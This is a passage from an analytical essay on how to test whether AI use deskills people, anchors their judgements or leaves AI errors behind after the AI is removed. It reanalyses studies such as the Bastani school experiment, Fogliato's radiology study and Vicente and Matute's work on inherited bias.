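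The same experiment shows how much a control group can change. Right after the conversations, belief in the misconception was 36.6 points lower (on a scale from 0 to 100) in the corrected group than in the neutral group. After two months the difference was 20.8 points. Only 6.0 points of this 15.8-point narrowing came from belief rising in the corrected group. The other 9.8 came from belief falling in the neutral group, which nobody had corrected. Regression to the mean may explain part of that fall, because the experimenters had targeted each person's most strongly held misconception. The split also depends on assumptions about the people who dropped out.

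**People who have never used the AI** make it possible to study the effects of several years of use, which is too long for an experiment. But they or their employers chose not to use it, so they may have differed from users from the start. Perhaps the weakest analysts adopted the model first because they needed it most, in which case H_a would be below H_c even if nobody had lost any skill. Or perhaps the keenest adopted it first, and their head start hides a loss. As AI spreads, the remaining never-users also become less typical, which makes them a worse comparison group.

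Earlier scores for both groups help here. Suppose the users' score stayed at 70 over the year while the never-users' rose from 64 to 70. The groups now score the same, but only the never-users improved. Comparing the two groups' changes gives better evidence than comparing only their current scores or only the users' scores over time, although people who start lower may have more room to improve.

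**Another way of using AI.** An employer who will use AI in any case needs to know which way of using it preserves more skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues stress that the comparison history need not be free of AI. However, this baseline can miss a loss of skill, because the difference between the groups is zero if both lost the same amount.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) avoids this by also including a group without AI. Among learners with an AI assistant, those who received feedback prompting them to reflect on how they were using it did better on a later unaided test and asked it for complete answers less often. Learners with access to the assistant did not do significantly worse than those who had no AI.

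The tester also has to assign participants a way of using AI, because letting them choose reintroduces selection bias. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found in two controlled studies that users who stayed mentally involved while working with an AI did better alone afterwards. But people who think hard with an AI probably think hard without one too, and the paper says its design can't establish that the involvement caused the better performance.

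The best of the four comparisons for testing whether AI use reduces people's skill is a randomised group without AI. Where that is impossible, I would next choose people who have never used AI, provided there are old scores for both them and the users. I would rank comparison with the person's own past last.

### A school experiment with three groups

The best-known experiment on unaided performance after AI use has a randomised control group and also compares two ways of using AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports on nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the pupils solved practice problems and then took an exam without any aids. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

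The classes differed only in what pupils could use during practice:

- The control group had textbooks and notes.
- The GPT Base group had a chat interface to GPT-4, much like ChatGPT, which would usually give the answer if a pupil asked for it.
- The GPT Tutor group had the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. Its prompt also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes.

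Independent graders marked the work on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT Base raised practice scores by 0.137 and GPT Tutor raised them by 0.361. On the exam, the estimated effects were −0.054 for GPT Base and −0.004 for GPT Tutor. Adding these effects to the control group's averages gives the following picture:

| Group | Practice | Exam | Practice minus exam | Exam, relative to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
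| Control | 0.284 | 0.321 | −0.037 | |
| GPT Base | 0.421 | 0.267 | 0.154 | −0.054 |
| GPT Tutor | 0.645 | 0.317 | 0.328 | −0.004 |

Someone who judged the tools by the gap between aided and unaided scores would conclude that GPT Tutor did more than twice as much damage as GPT Base. Compared with the control group, however, GPT Tutor pupils did almost exactly as well on the exam. Their gap is large because the tool helped them so much during practice. (The gap isn't a clean measure here anyway. Control pupils did better on the exam than in practice even though they had lost their books, so the exam problems may have been easier.)

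Asking the pupils how well they did would not have replaced the control group. Those with GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than control pupils rated theirs, but they had not performed better. Those with GPT Base did worse than control pupils but didn't notice.

The exam took place minutes after the practice, so any loss it detected might have been temporary, whereas deskilling is by definition lasting. The pupils were also still learning the material, so a low score would more naturally mean that they had learned less from the session than that they had lost an ability.

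### Why the number of classrooms matters

The 0.054 loss is 17% of the control group's average exam score, and that percentage made the study famous. Whether the loss is distinguishable from chance depends on whether one treats each result or each classroom as an independent observation. The data contain 2,848 results, one for each pupil in each session, but the experimenters assigned whole classrooms to the three groups. There were only 44 classrooms: 17 control, 13 GPT Base and 14 GPT Tutor.

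Pupils in the same classroom share a teacher, a time of day and any disruption, such as the late arrival of laptops in one GPT Base session. Their results therefore tend to be high or low together, which statisticians call clustering.

Imagine an experiment with one AI class and one control class of 25 pupils each. If the AI class does worse, the AI may be responsible, or its teacher may be. Putting another hundred pupils into the same two rooms wouldn't settle the matter, but adding more classrooms would. More generally, if each classroom supplies m results and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a group's average is larger by a factor of about

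1 + (m − 1)ρ

than it would be for the same number of unrelated results. Here m is about 65. Even a correlation of 0.1 then gives a factor of 7.4, and 2,848 results carry about as much information as 385 unrelated ones.

The actual data show an effect of this size. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes a simple comparison of averages that ignores classrooms. It puts the effect of GPT Base on the exam at −0.035, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of effects compatible with the data) from −0.057 to −0.012. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues took classrooms into account in a simple comparison and got the same −0.035, but their interval is three times as wide, from −0.102 to 0.033, and includes zero.

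Bastani and colleagues' main analysis, which produced the −0.054, allowed for clustering and adjusted for factors such as earlier grades and the teacher. But the standard allowance for clustering uses the classrooms in the study to estimate how much classrooms vary. It works well when there are many classrooms spread evenly over the groups, but when there are few or they are spread unevenly, it tends to make the result look more certain than it is.

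The adjustment for teachers made the imbalance worse. It compares classrooms that have the same teacher but different tools. Six of the 13 GPT Base classrooms could not be compared this way because their teachers had no classroom in another group.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues repeated the main analysis with corrections designed for this situation. One correction enlarges the standard error and reduces the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information behind the estimate of uncertainty. For the GPT Base exam effect, the degrees of freedom fell from 43 to about 11. The estimate stayed at −0.054, but its 95% interval widened from [−0.100, −0.009] to [−0.124, 0.015].

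They also tried a method that relies less on formulas. They assumed that GPT Base has no effect on the exam, randomly flipped the sign of the unexplained part of the scores, always for a whole classroom at once, and recalculated the result. They repeated this 9,999 times. About 10% of the recalculated results were at least as extreme as the real one, so the exam loss is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

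The gains during practice easily survived both corrections. The exam loss also depended on which adjustments were made. Without the adjustment for teachers, it shrank from 0.054 to 0.020. The estimate was negative in all five versions that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues report, so a loss still seems more likely than a gain. But the experiment doesn't establish a loss, and the 17% figure should not be reported as a finding without its interval. Tsipursky reported it without one six days after the date on the reanalysis.

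### No significant difference and no difference

The reanalysis does not show that GPT Base did no harm, either. The interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of 0.124, which is more than twice the published figure and almost 40% of the control group's average. A result can be non-significant because the effect is tiny or because the experiment is too small to measure it.

To show that a difference is too small to matter, a tester needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that counts as negligible. The tester then runs two tests, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin. If each test uses a 5% significance level, both succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin in both directions.

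The corrected results of the school experiment give a rough 90% interval for GPT Base from about −0.11 to just above zero. The effect would count as negligible only with an equivalence margin above 0.11, which is a third of the control group's average score, and no school would call a loss that large negligible. The result is inconclusive because it shows neither a significant loss nor equivalence.

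GPT Tutor comes much closer. Its 90% interval runs from about −0.035 to 0.027, so it would pass with a margin of 0.04 but fail with one of 0.03. A margin of 0.05 would be hard to defend when a loss of 0.054 was enough to alarm readers around the world, and 0.04 isn't much easier to defend. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reserve the term "preservation" for cases where people do better with AI and their later unaided scores fall within a justified margin. Nobody has justified a margin for this exam, so they report only that they detected no later difference. *Designing Against Deskilling* likewise found no significant loss from access to its AI assistant, but that result alone doesn't show that the assistant left the learners' skill intact.

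The tester has to fix the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise it is too easy to pick one that gives the desired answer. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues illustrate this with the experiment on misconceptions, where they tested whether the AI conversation's advantage over the textbook passage had stayed the same for two months. The estimated change was 1.6 points, with a 90% interval from −4.1 to 7.2. That counts as "no change" with a margin of 7.5 or 10 points, but not with a margin of 5. They had chosen all three margins after the data were available, so they reported all three results and treated none as decisive. They also pointed out that the initial advantage was only 9.8 points, so with a margin of 7.5 it could shrink by three quarters and still count as stable.

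The analyst's employer should base the margin on the decision that depends on the test. If H_a − H_c shows a real loss, the remedy is a monthly report written without AI, which takes twelve working days a year. The employer should decide how large a loss would justify that time, and write the number down before anyone takes the test. A smaller margin requires more participants, so a firm with a handful of analysts may be able to rule out a disastrous loss of skill but not a moderate one.

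## Testing for anchoring while the AI is in use

Comparing the analyst's unaided work with that of similar colleagues can reveal lost skill but is a poor way to detect anchoring, which can happen the first time someone sees an AI's answer. A tester can look for anchoring while the AI is in use, but it is hard to decide how much influence is too much.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that researchers are too quick to describe following an AI as anchoring. Many anchors are sensible starting points, unlike the number on Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune. Someone pricing a four-bedroom house, for example, can start from the sale price of the three-bedroom house next door and add something for the extra room. An AI's answer is usually a sensible starting point too, so using it isn't a bias, even when the answer turns out to be wrong.

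Collins suspects that people more often move too little. He went back to the data from an experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which some people who used a statistical model could change ten of its forecasts. On average, their changes made the forecasts worse.

### How far a judgement should move

Psychologists measure the influence of advice by how far a person moves towards it:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

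In the earlier example, the analyst's own forecast was 4% and the model's was 10%. A final forecast of 7% gives a weight of (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5, and a final forecast of 9% gives 0.83. The weight is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it outright.

The right weight depends on how accurate the two forecasts are. Suppose neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are independent, with variance s² for the analyst and t² for the model. If she gives the model a weight of w, the variance of her final error is

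(1 − w)² s² + w² t²

and this is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + t²).

If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the model's typical error is half the size of hers, its variance is a quarter of hers and the best weight is 0.8, which gives a forecast of 8.8%.

The errors may not be independent, because the analyst and the model read many of the same company filings. When the two are equally accurate, this doesn't change the best weight, although averaging helps less. When they aren't, it can change the best weight a lot. If the errors have covariance c, the best weight is (s² − c) / (s² + t² − 2c). If the model's typical error is half of hers and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, we can set s² = 4, t² = 1 and c = 1, which gives a weight of 1. She should then copy the model's forecast unchanged, which would look like extreme anchoring to anyone who didn't know the two track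 records.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, less than they gave their own judgement. In its experiment, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate shown. The AI's estimate had nearly as much influence on the second estimate as the expert's own first one. The paper treats this as confirmation of anchoring bias, but nearly equal weights are about right for an independent and equally accurate adviser, and the experts were more accurate with the AI than without it. The two-week break probably also inflates the AI's share, because an expert who looks at an image again will give a somewhat different figure even without advice, which makes the first estimate a weaker predictor of the second.

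The same problem affects another of their results. In about 7% of the aided estimates, an expert whose unaided estimate was on the right side of a clinical threshold moved to the wrong side, where the AI's estimate also was. Some of those changes might have happened without the AI, but the experiment can't show how many because it had no group that made both estimates alone.

The weight of advice is also awkward to calculate. It is undefined when the advice equals the initial judgement, and it can be huge when the two are close. Researchers therefore often exclude cases where the gap is small and cut off values below 0 or above 1, which hides overreactions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) did both and found an average weight of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. When it estimated the weights with a statistical model instead, both were 0.55. A tester who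 compares the average weight with 0.5 could therefore reach opposite conclusions depending on the method, so it is important to choose the method before collecting the data.

### Three manipulations

A person can be right to give the AI's advice a large weight, so a tester has to change something whose proper effect on the judgement is known. There are three main ways to do this.

One test is to vary whether people judge before or after they see the AI's answer. The order adds no information, so someone with the same evidence and AI answer should reach the same final judgement either way. If the final judgements differ, at least one group is making a mistake, but the comparison doesn't show which. Either group may stay too close to the answer that came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

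Another approach is to plant wrong answers. If the experimenter chooses at random where the AI will be wrong, a fall in accuracy on those questions must be due to the AI. The size of the fall shows how much harm the errors do but, as with the Bansal experiment, harm alone doesn't prove anchoring. Planting errors also makes the AI less accurate than participants have reason to expect.

The cleanest test uses advice that people know to be uninformative, as with the wheel. The tester could let the analyst watch a computer draw a growth rate at random before she makes her forecast. She should give that number no weight, so any movement towards it is a bias, and the tester doesn't need to work out how accurate the AI is. The drawback is that people who are swayed by a random number may still use informative advice sensibly.

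Participants must know that the advice is useless. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an experiment by Springer and colleagues in which people trusted random predictions, but the experimenters had described them as accurate. The experiments below all rely on order or planted errors, although one comes close to using an uninformative signal.

### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

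Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) ran that experiment in *Who Goes First?*, asking 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the X-ray. The other eight entered a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the output. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%. With so few participants, this difference only just met the study's lenient standard for significance (p = 0.07).

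The flags allow a sharper comparison. The radiologists saw a confidence score for every finding, and a red flag appeared when the score was 60% or more. The flag added very little information, since a score of 61% is almost the same evidence as one of 59%. Yet in the group that saw the AI's output from the start, the probability of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold. In the group that judged first, the jump was 11 points, and most of it probably has some other cause, because those radiologists hardly changed any diagnoses after they saw the flags. The flag may have helped people interpret the score, but it is hard to see how that could justify such a large difference between the groups, so the difference looks like real anchoring.

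However, judging first didn't make the radiologists more accurate. They revised only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, although the AI alone was right 94% of the time and neither group did better than 91%. Fogliato and colleagues also found that, on the findings experts were least likely to disagree about, the group that saw the AI's output at once was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). Judging first seems to have protected the radiologists from the AI's errors mainly by leading them to ignore the AI, even when it was right.

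Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and judge whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI gave the right verdict in two cases and the wrong verdict in a third case. One group saw the AI's verdict, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement with the verdict off the screen. The other group gave their own judgement first, then saw the AI's verdict and confirmed or changed it. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of the people who gave their own judgement first judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen its verdict.

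This large difference measures the effect of seeing a wrong verdict at all, not the effect of order, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the AI's verdict when they gave that answer. A fair test of order compares the groups' answers after both had seen the verdict. At that step, 43.2% of those who had judged first were right, against 34.2% of the others. The difference is not significant, and with about 75 people in each group, the data are compatible with anything from a small disadvantage of judging first to an advantage of more than 20 percentage points.

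Only 25 of the 150 people went along with the wrong verdict in that step. Another 67 chose the only remaining option, a "medium" probability of guilt, which counted as inaccurate. But someone who gave equal weight to the statements suggesting innocence and the AI's report of a high probability of guilt would also choose medium. Whether that equal weighting is a bias depends on how far people should have trusted the AI, and nobody had told them how accurate it was.

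The second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, lets us estimate how much weight people gave the AI's verdict. When the statements suggested innocence, people who had already seen the AI's wrong verdict rated guilt at 28.2 on average, against 18.1 for people who had not. When the statements suggested guilt, the averages were 70.8 and 79.8. If we count the AI's "high" as 100 and its "low" as 0, people gave its verdict a weight of just over 0.1. Order again made no detectable difference once everyone had the verdict on the screen.

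An older experiment gave more support for judging first. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. Taken together, these three designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions but did not eliminate it.

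*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment that combines the order of advice with warnings about its accuracy, in a forecasting task inspired by aviation. The design is promising because a warning should change how much people trust the AI, whereas the order should not. Suffel has not yet reported results.

The largest body of evidence suggests that people stay too close to their own answers. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, and when it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. The AI was right in about 62% of the disagreements, so people who always switched would have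 been right that often. Their actual switching rates imply that they were right in only about 52% of them.

Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI each answer alone. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. Across the ten datasets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. Some of the gain may come from adding a second person, who was needed in 22% to 49% of cases.

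Given these results, an analyst who anchors will probably drift less towards the model's forecast if she writes down her own before seeing it, but she may then ignore the model when it is right. Her employer could avoid both problems by combining the two forecasts with a fixed weight calculated from their track records.

### Planted errors

Rastogi and colleagues planted errors to find out whether more time reduces anchoring. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a class, with help from a simple statistical model. They told participants that the model was 85% accurate and chose the 15 practice cases to match. They then reversed the model's correct prediction in 8 of the 36 test cases. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds per case and 67% of the time when they had 25 seconds.

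The paper defines anchoring precisely. Leaving aside prior beliefs, its model of a yes-or-no judgement amounts to

final odds = (odds from one's own evidence) × (odds from the AI's answer)^β

β is 1 for a rational person and above 1 for a person who anchors. But the experiment measured only how often people agreed with the model, and agreement also rises when people have good reason to think the model is accurate.

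Suppose someone who is right 70% of the time on her own disagrees with a model that she believes is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. The odds that the model is right are (0.85 / 0.15) / (0.70 / 0.30), or about 2.4 to 1, a probability of 71%, so she should switch to its answer. However, because of the reversals and a drop in the model's real accuracy, the predictions in the test were only 58% accurate. At that accuracy, the probability falls to 37% and she should keep her own answer. Participants who followed the model therefore seem biased only if the tester judges them by the 58% accuracy, which the experimenters had concealed from them. Collins is reluctant to call behaviour biased when it rests on information designed to deceive.

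He also points out that people may have deferred to the model unless they saw a clear reason not to, rather than adjusting away from an anchor, in which case more time would let them find more such reasons. In a second experiment, people with the model did better than people without it on the cases it got right and worse on the cases it got wrong. Overall accuracy was much the same because the model was about as good as an unaided person.

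Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, planted errors in a chatbot's answers. Their three experiments included 1,372 people and used seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a less obvious right one. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working out their own.

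The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones that the puzzles tempt people to give anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, because it compares people who had access to the chatbot with people who didn't. But those with access opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer. If the chatbot had no effect when they left it closed, opening it reduced their accuracy by 14.3 / 0.528, or about 27 percentage points. By the same calculation, opening it raised their accuracy by about 46 points when it was right.

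These effects are large, but they don't establish anchoring. Participants couldn't know that someone had rigged the chatbot to be wrong about half the time, and an ordinary chatbot would usually get such puzzles right. Their average confidence was also higher with access to the chatbot (77.0% against 65.3%), as we would expect if they believed it. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

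### Telling anchoring from justified trust and low effort

People may follow an AI because its record justifies it, because checking is too much work, or because they can't move far enough from an answer they have seen. To identify justified trust, a tester needs to know how accurate the AI and the person are alone, how far their errors overlap, and what the person has reason to believe about the AI. The simplest way to control that belief is to tell participants the AI's actual record. The tester can give one group an AI that has been right 85% of the time and another group one that has been right 60% of the time, and check whether people follow the second one less.

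It also helps to separate how readily people accept advice from how well they recognise good advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Berger and colleagues measure the two components with signal detection theory. They start with the share of correct advice that people adopt against their own first answer, H, and the share of incorrect advice that they adopt, F. A function z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve, and then

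d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Someone who can't tell good advice from bad has a d′ of zero. A positive c means that someone is generally reluctant to take advice, and a negative c means that they are generally ready to take it. The average rates in the ten datasets, 34% and 20%, give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were not very good at recognising correct advice and were reluctant to take any.

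Anchoring on the AI should make c lower than the AI's record justifies. A low d′ is much weaker evidence of anchoring, because it may only mean that the task is hard. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why the two should be measured separately. Its AI was right in 75% of trials, so people would have scored 75% on appropriate reliance by always following it. Showing them more detailed advice and explanations raised their score from 61.8% to 66.9%, but this was because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling when it was wrong.

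Low effort is harder to isolate. Shaw and Nave's third experiment paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they rejected it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also did much better on a puzzle without the chatbot (64.2% against 42.4%), which suggests that the control group wasn't trying very hard. But the feedback also taught people that the chatbot was unreliable, so the higher rejection rate could reflect greater effort, a justified loss of trust, or both.

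The harm done by wrong answers didn't clearly shrink either. When the chatbot was wrong, accuracy was 11.7 points below the unaided level in the control group and 18.7 points below it in the group with payment and feedback. (Each person solved only one unaided puzzle, so the difference between these two figures is imprecise.)

Another experiment suggests that effort explains only part of the effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to wrong advice reduced accuracy by 17.6 percentage points. Raising the stakes recovered an estimated 1.5 points, or at most about 7 within the margin of error. If the higher stakes made people try harder, most of the harm had a cause other than lack of effort. That cause could be justified trust, so this isn't direct evidence of anchoring.

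A tester who wants to distinguish the three explanations can combine several changes:

| Change | Justified trust | Low effort | Anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a number that people know is random | They ignore it | Some may copy it | They move towards it |
| Truthfully report a worse record for the AI | They reduce its weight to the new best value | They change little | They reduce its weight too little |
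| Pay more for accuracy, without feedback | They change little | They check more and copy fewer errors | They change little |

The last row is the least reliable, because anchoring and low effort may overlap. Rastogi and colleagues cite a theory by Lieder and colleagues in which moving away from an anchor takes effort, and people stop when further adjustment is no longer worth the time. On that theory, higher pay should also reduce anchoring, although it didn't for the volunteers who watched the wheel of fortune. So an effect that shrinks when people have more time or earn more for accuracy could be either anchoring or low effort.

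The analyst's employer could start with the random-number test, which requires no estimate of anyone's accuracy. If her forecasts for unfamiliar companies follow a figure she has just watched a computer draw at random, even when she earns a bonus for accuracy, she is anchoring. If they don't, and the weight she gives the model's real forecasts fits its record, the employer has no good reason to change the order in which she works, and doing so might make her forecasts worse.

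## Testing whether the AI's errors remain after it is removed

The random-number test shows whether the analyst follows a number in front of her. But a model can also influence her during the outage, when she has no AI answer to look at. Suppose it has always overestimated the growth of young companies and she now does the same. Her unaided forecasts for those companies will be too high, which will lower her average score. An employer who looks only at H_a − H_c will conclude that she has lost skill and needs practice, but practice won't correct the error unless somebody points it out.

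The kind of error a forecaster makes after the AI is removed is the best clue to the cause. If she has lost skill, her errors tend to vary, with some forecasts too high and others too low, for old companies as well as young ones. If she has carried over an error from the AI, she mainly repeats that error.

### A diagnostic error that outlasted the AI

Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, looked for this pattern in 86 medical students. The students diagnosed a fictitious disease from pictures of invented tissue samples, each made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. They only had to judge which colour was more common. A mostly dark sample meant "positive" for some students and "negative" for the others.

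In the first phase, everyone classified 60 samples. Half the students worked alone and half received advice from a simulated AI. The AI classified 50 samples correctly, but it classified all ten samples with 40% dark cells as if they were mostly dark. The students got no feedback and no information about the AI's accuracy. In the second phase, everyone classified 25 new samples without AI. Five of these had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer.

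With the AI's advice, students misclassified 35% of the samples that were 40% dark, compared with 1% in the control group. After the AI was removed, they still misclassified 26% of them, while the control group remained at 1%. The error also spread to samples that were 50% dark, which the AI had never classified. Students who had used the AI classified 76% of these as mostly dark, compared with 39% in the control group. On all other samples, the former AI users made almost no errors and the control group erred on 2%.

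These rates imply that, on the 20 unaided samples that had a right answer, the former AI users were right about 93% of the time and the control group about 98%. A tester who saw only the totals could easily mistake the five-point difference for lost skill.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the published significance tests treat every answer as independent, although each student gave many. The main results, differences of 25 and 37 points, would still exceed three standard errors even if every student had got all five samples of a type right or all five wrong, so that 43 students supplied only 43 independent results per group. On the same assumption, the two-point advantage on the other samples would be about one standard error, so it may be due to chance.

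### How one shifted threshold explains the results

If the two-point advantage is real, the AI seems to have taught the students something useful as well as something false. Vicente and colleagues read the advantage as a modest gain in skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the students may have absorbed a single shifted threshold.

The correct rule is to call a sample mostly dark if more than 50% of its cells are dark. The AI's advice was consistent with a threshold between 30% and 40%. Suppose a student's threshold drops from 50% to 45%, and her estimates of the share of dark cells have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The first two columns of figures below follow from these assumptions, and the last two are the actual results of the unaided phase.

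| Unaided samples | Threshold 50% | Threshold 45% | Control group | Former AI users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% dark: errors | 2% | 16% | 1% | 26% |
| 50% dark: called mostly dark | 50% | 84% | 39% | 76% |
| 30%, 60% or 70% dark: errors | 0.8% | 0.1% | 2% | About 0% |

The shift raises errors on samples that are 40% dark because they are now only one standard deviation from the threshold instead of two. It reduces errors on samples that are 60% dark because they are now three standard deviations away. The student has become no better at seeing how dark a sample is, yet she does better on some samples and worse on others. (The real students probably varied, with some shifting a long way and others not at all.)

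### A learned rule or a slow return to careful work

A less interesting possible cause of the carry-over is that people stopped looking carefully while they had advice and needed time to take control again. Vicente and Matute (2023) suggested this explanation in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, which reported earlier experiments with the same task. Their other suggestion was that people may have learned a new criterion from the AI.

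Samples that are 60% dark help decide between these explanations because they are exactly as hard as samples that are 40% dark. People who are careless or have lost skill should make more errors on both. In the second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, former AI users misclassified 18% of the samples that were 40% dark, compared with 5% in the control group. On samples that were 60% dark, the rates were 2% and 3%. This strongly suggests that the former AI users had learned a criterion.

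How much of the error remains is less clear. In that experiment, the error rate on samples that were 40% dark fell from 35% to 18% when the AI was removed. In a third experiment, with 197 people, it fell only from 37% to 33%. About 81% of the participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so noticing mistakes is not enough to prevent carry-over. Half of the participants did the task alone before they got the AI, but this didn't protect them either. Their error rate on the 40% dark samples rose from 7% to 37% once they had its advice.

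Vicente and Matute write that the AI's bias can influence people in the long term. But in these experiments and the one with medical students, the unaided phase came straight after the aided one, so they can't show whether the effect lasts even a week. Vicente and colleagues recommend testing again after a suitable break. The evidence from real clinical work is thinner. Vicente and Matute cite a case study in which Kwong and colleagues reported that clinicians' decisions changed after repeated exposure to an AI's predictions, apparently because the clinicians had guessed its criteria.

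Warning people about AI errors reduces carry-over to some extent. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), Vicente and Matute told some students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and others that it was right 80% of the time. These descriptions are equivalent, but students told the error rate were less likely to follow wrong advice or repeat the error later. A general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced carry-over in a second experiment. In a third, however, people who had received AI support still made more errors than people who had worked alone, even with a warning. A tester therefore needs to tell all AI users the same thing about the AI's accuracy. Otherwise, the effects of what they were told may be mistaken for other differences in carry-over.

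### Feedback and the readiness to answer "positive"

The medical students in the first experiment did not find out whether their answers were right. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) gave that information to some of the 289 medical students in their study, which Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed. One group received only the AI's advice, another also saw how confident the AI was, and a third learned after every case whether they and the AI had been right. All the students then diagnosed 70 cases without AI. In 30 of these, the right answer depended on a criterion nobody had explained to them.

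| Unaided accuracy | Advice | Advice and confidence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30 cases) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.8% |
| Known criteria (40 cases) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| All 70 cases | 65.3% | 65.5% | 66.3% |

Cabitza and Vicente interpret the first row as evidence that students learned the hidden criterion from feedback. The advantage over advice alone is 7.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 15.1. (The experimenters assigned students to groups by month of birth, which is probably harmless but is not true randomisation.)

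However, the right answer was "positive" in all 30 cases, so students could have scored better just by answering "positive" more readily when they saw one of the known signs, without learning anything about the hidden one. The second row fits this explanation. Compared with advice alone, feedback led the average student to get about 2.3 more hidden-criterion cases right, but about 1.6 fewer of the others. Students who had learned the criterion should have kept most of the gain without that loss.

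The experimenters could settle the question by adding cases that show the same known sign but lack the hidden one, so that the right answer is "negative". Suppose students given only advice called 30% of these lookalike cases positive. They called 48.0% of the hidden-criterion cases positive, so their d′, the measure of discrimination that Berger and colleagues used for advice, would be 0.47. If the feedback group called 37% of the lookalikes positive, their d′ would be almost the same (0.48), and nearly all their gain would come from being readier to say "positive". If they called only 30% positive, their d′ would be 0.67, and they would have become better at telling the cases apart.

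The experiments with tissue samples avoid this problem because the AI's wrong advice was "positive" for some people and "negative" for others, so a general preference for either answer would mostly cancel out.

### When the AI leaves an opinion behind

Carry-over is harder to interpret when there is no right answer. In a 2023 experiment that Zhao cites, Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a version of GPT-3, now a very old model, that the experimenters had set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

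This could be anchoring, if people stayed too close to the text the model had suggested. It could also be persuasion, if the model's reasons changed their minds, or learning, if it told them facts they hadn't known. They may also have wanted their survey answers to agree with what they had just written. A survey taken immediately after the writing can't distinguish these explanations. Whether the result counts as anchoring also depends on how informative the AI's answer is, and nobody can say how much weight a model's opinion of social media deserves.

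A tester can still narrow down the possibilities in several ways:

- Give another group the model's arguments as plain text, with no writing task. If their views shift as much, the arguments are enough to explain the effect.
- Ask about a related issue that the model never mentioned. New reasons or facts may change people's views on it, but a remembered sentence about something else probably won't.
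- Reveal that the model was set up to argue for one side. People who had taken it for a neutral source should then move back towards their old view, whereas people who found its reasons convincing may have no cause to.
- Ask again weeks later, when people are less concerned about agreeing with their own post.

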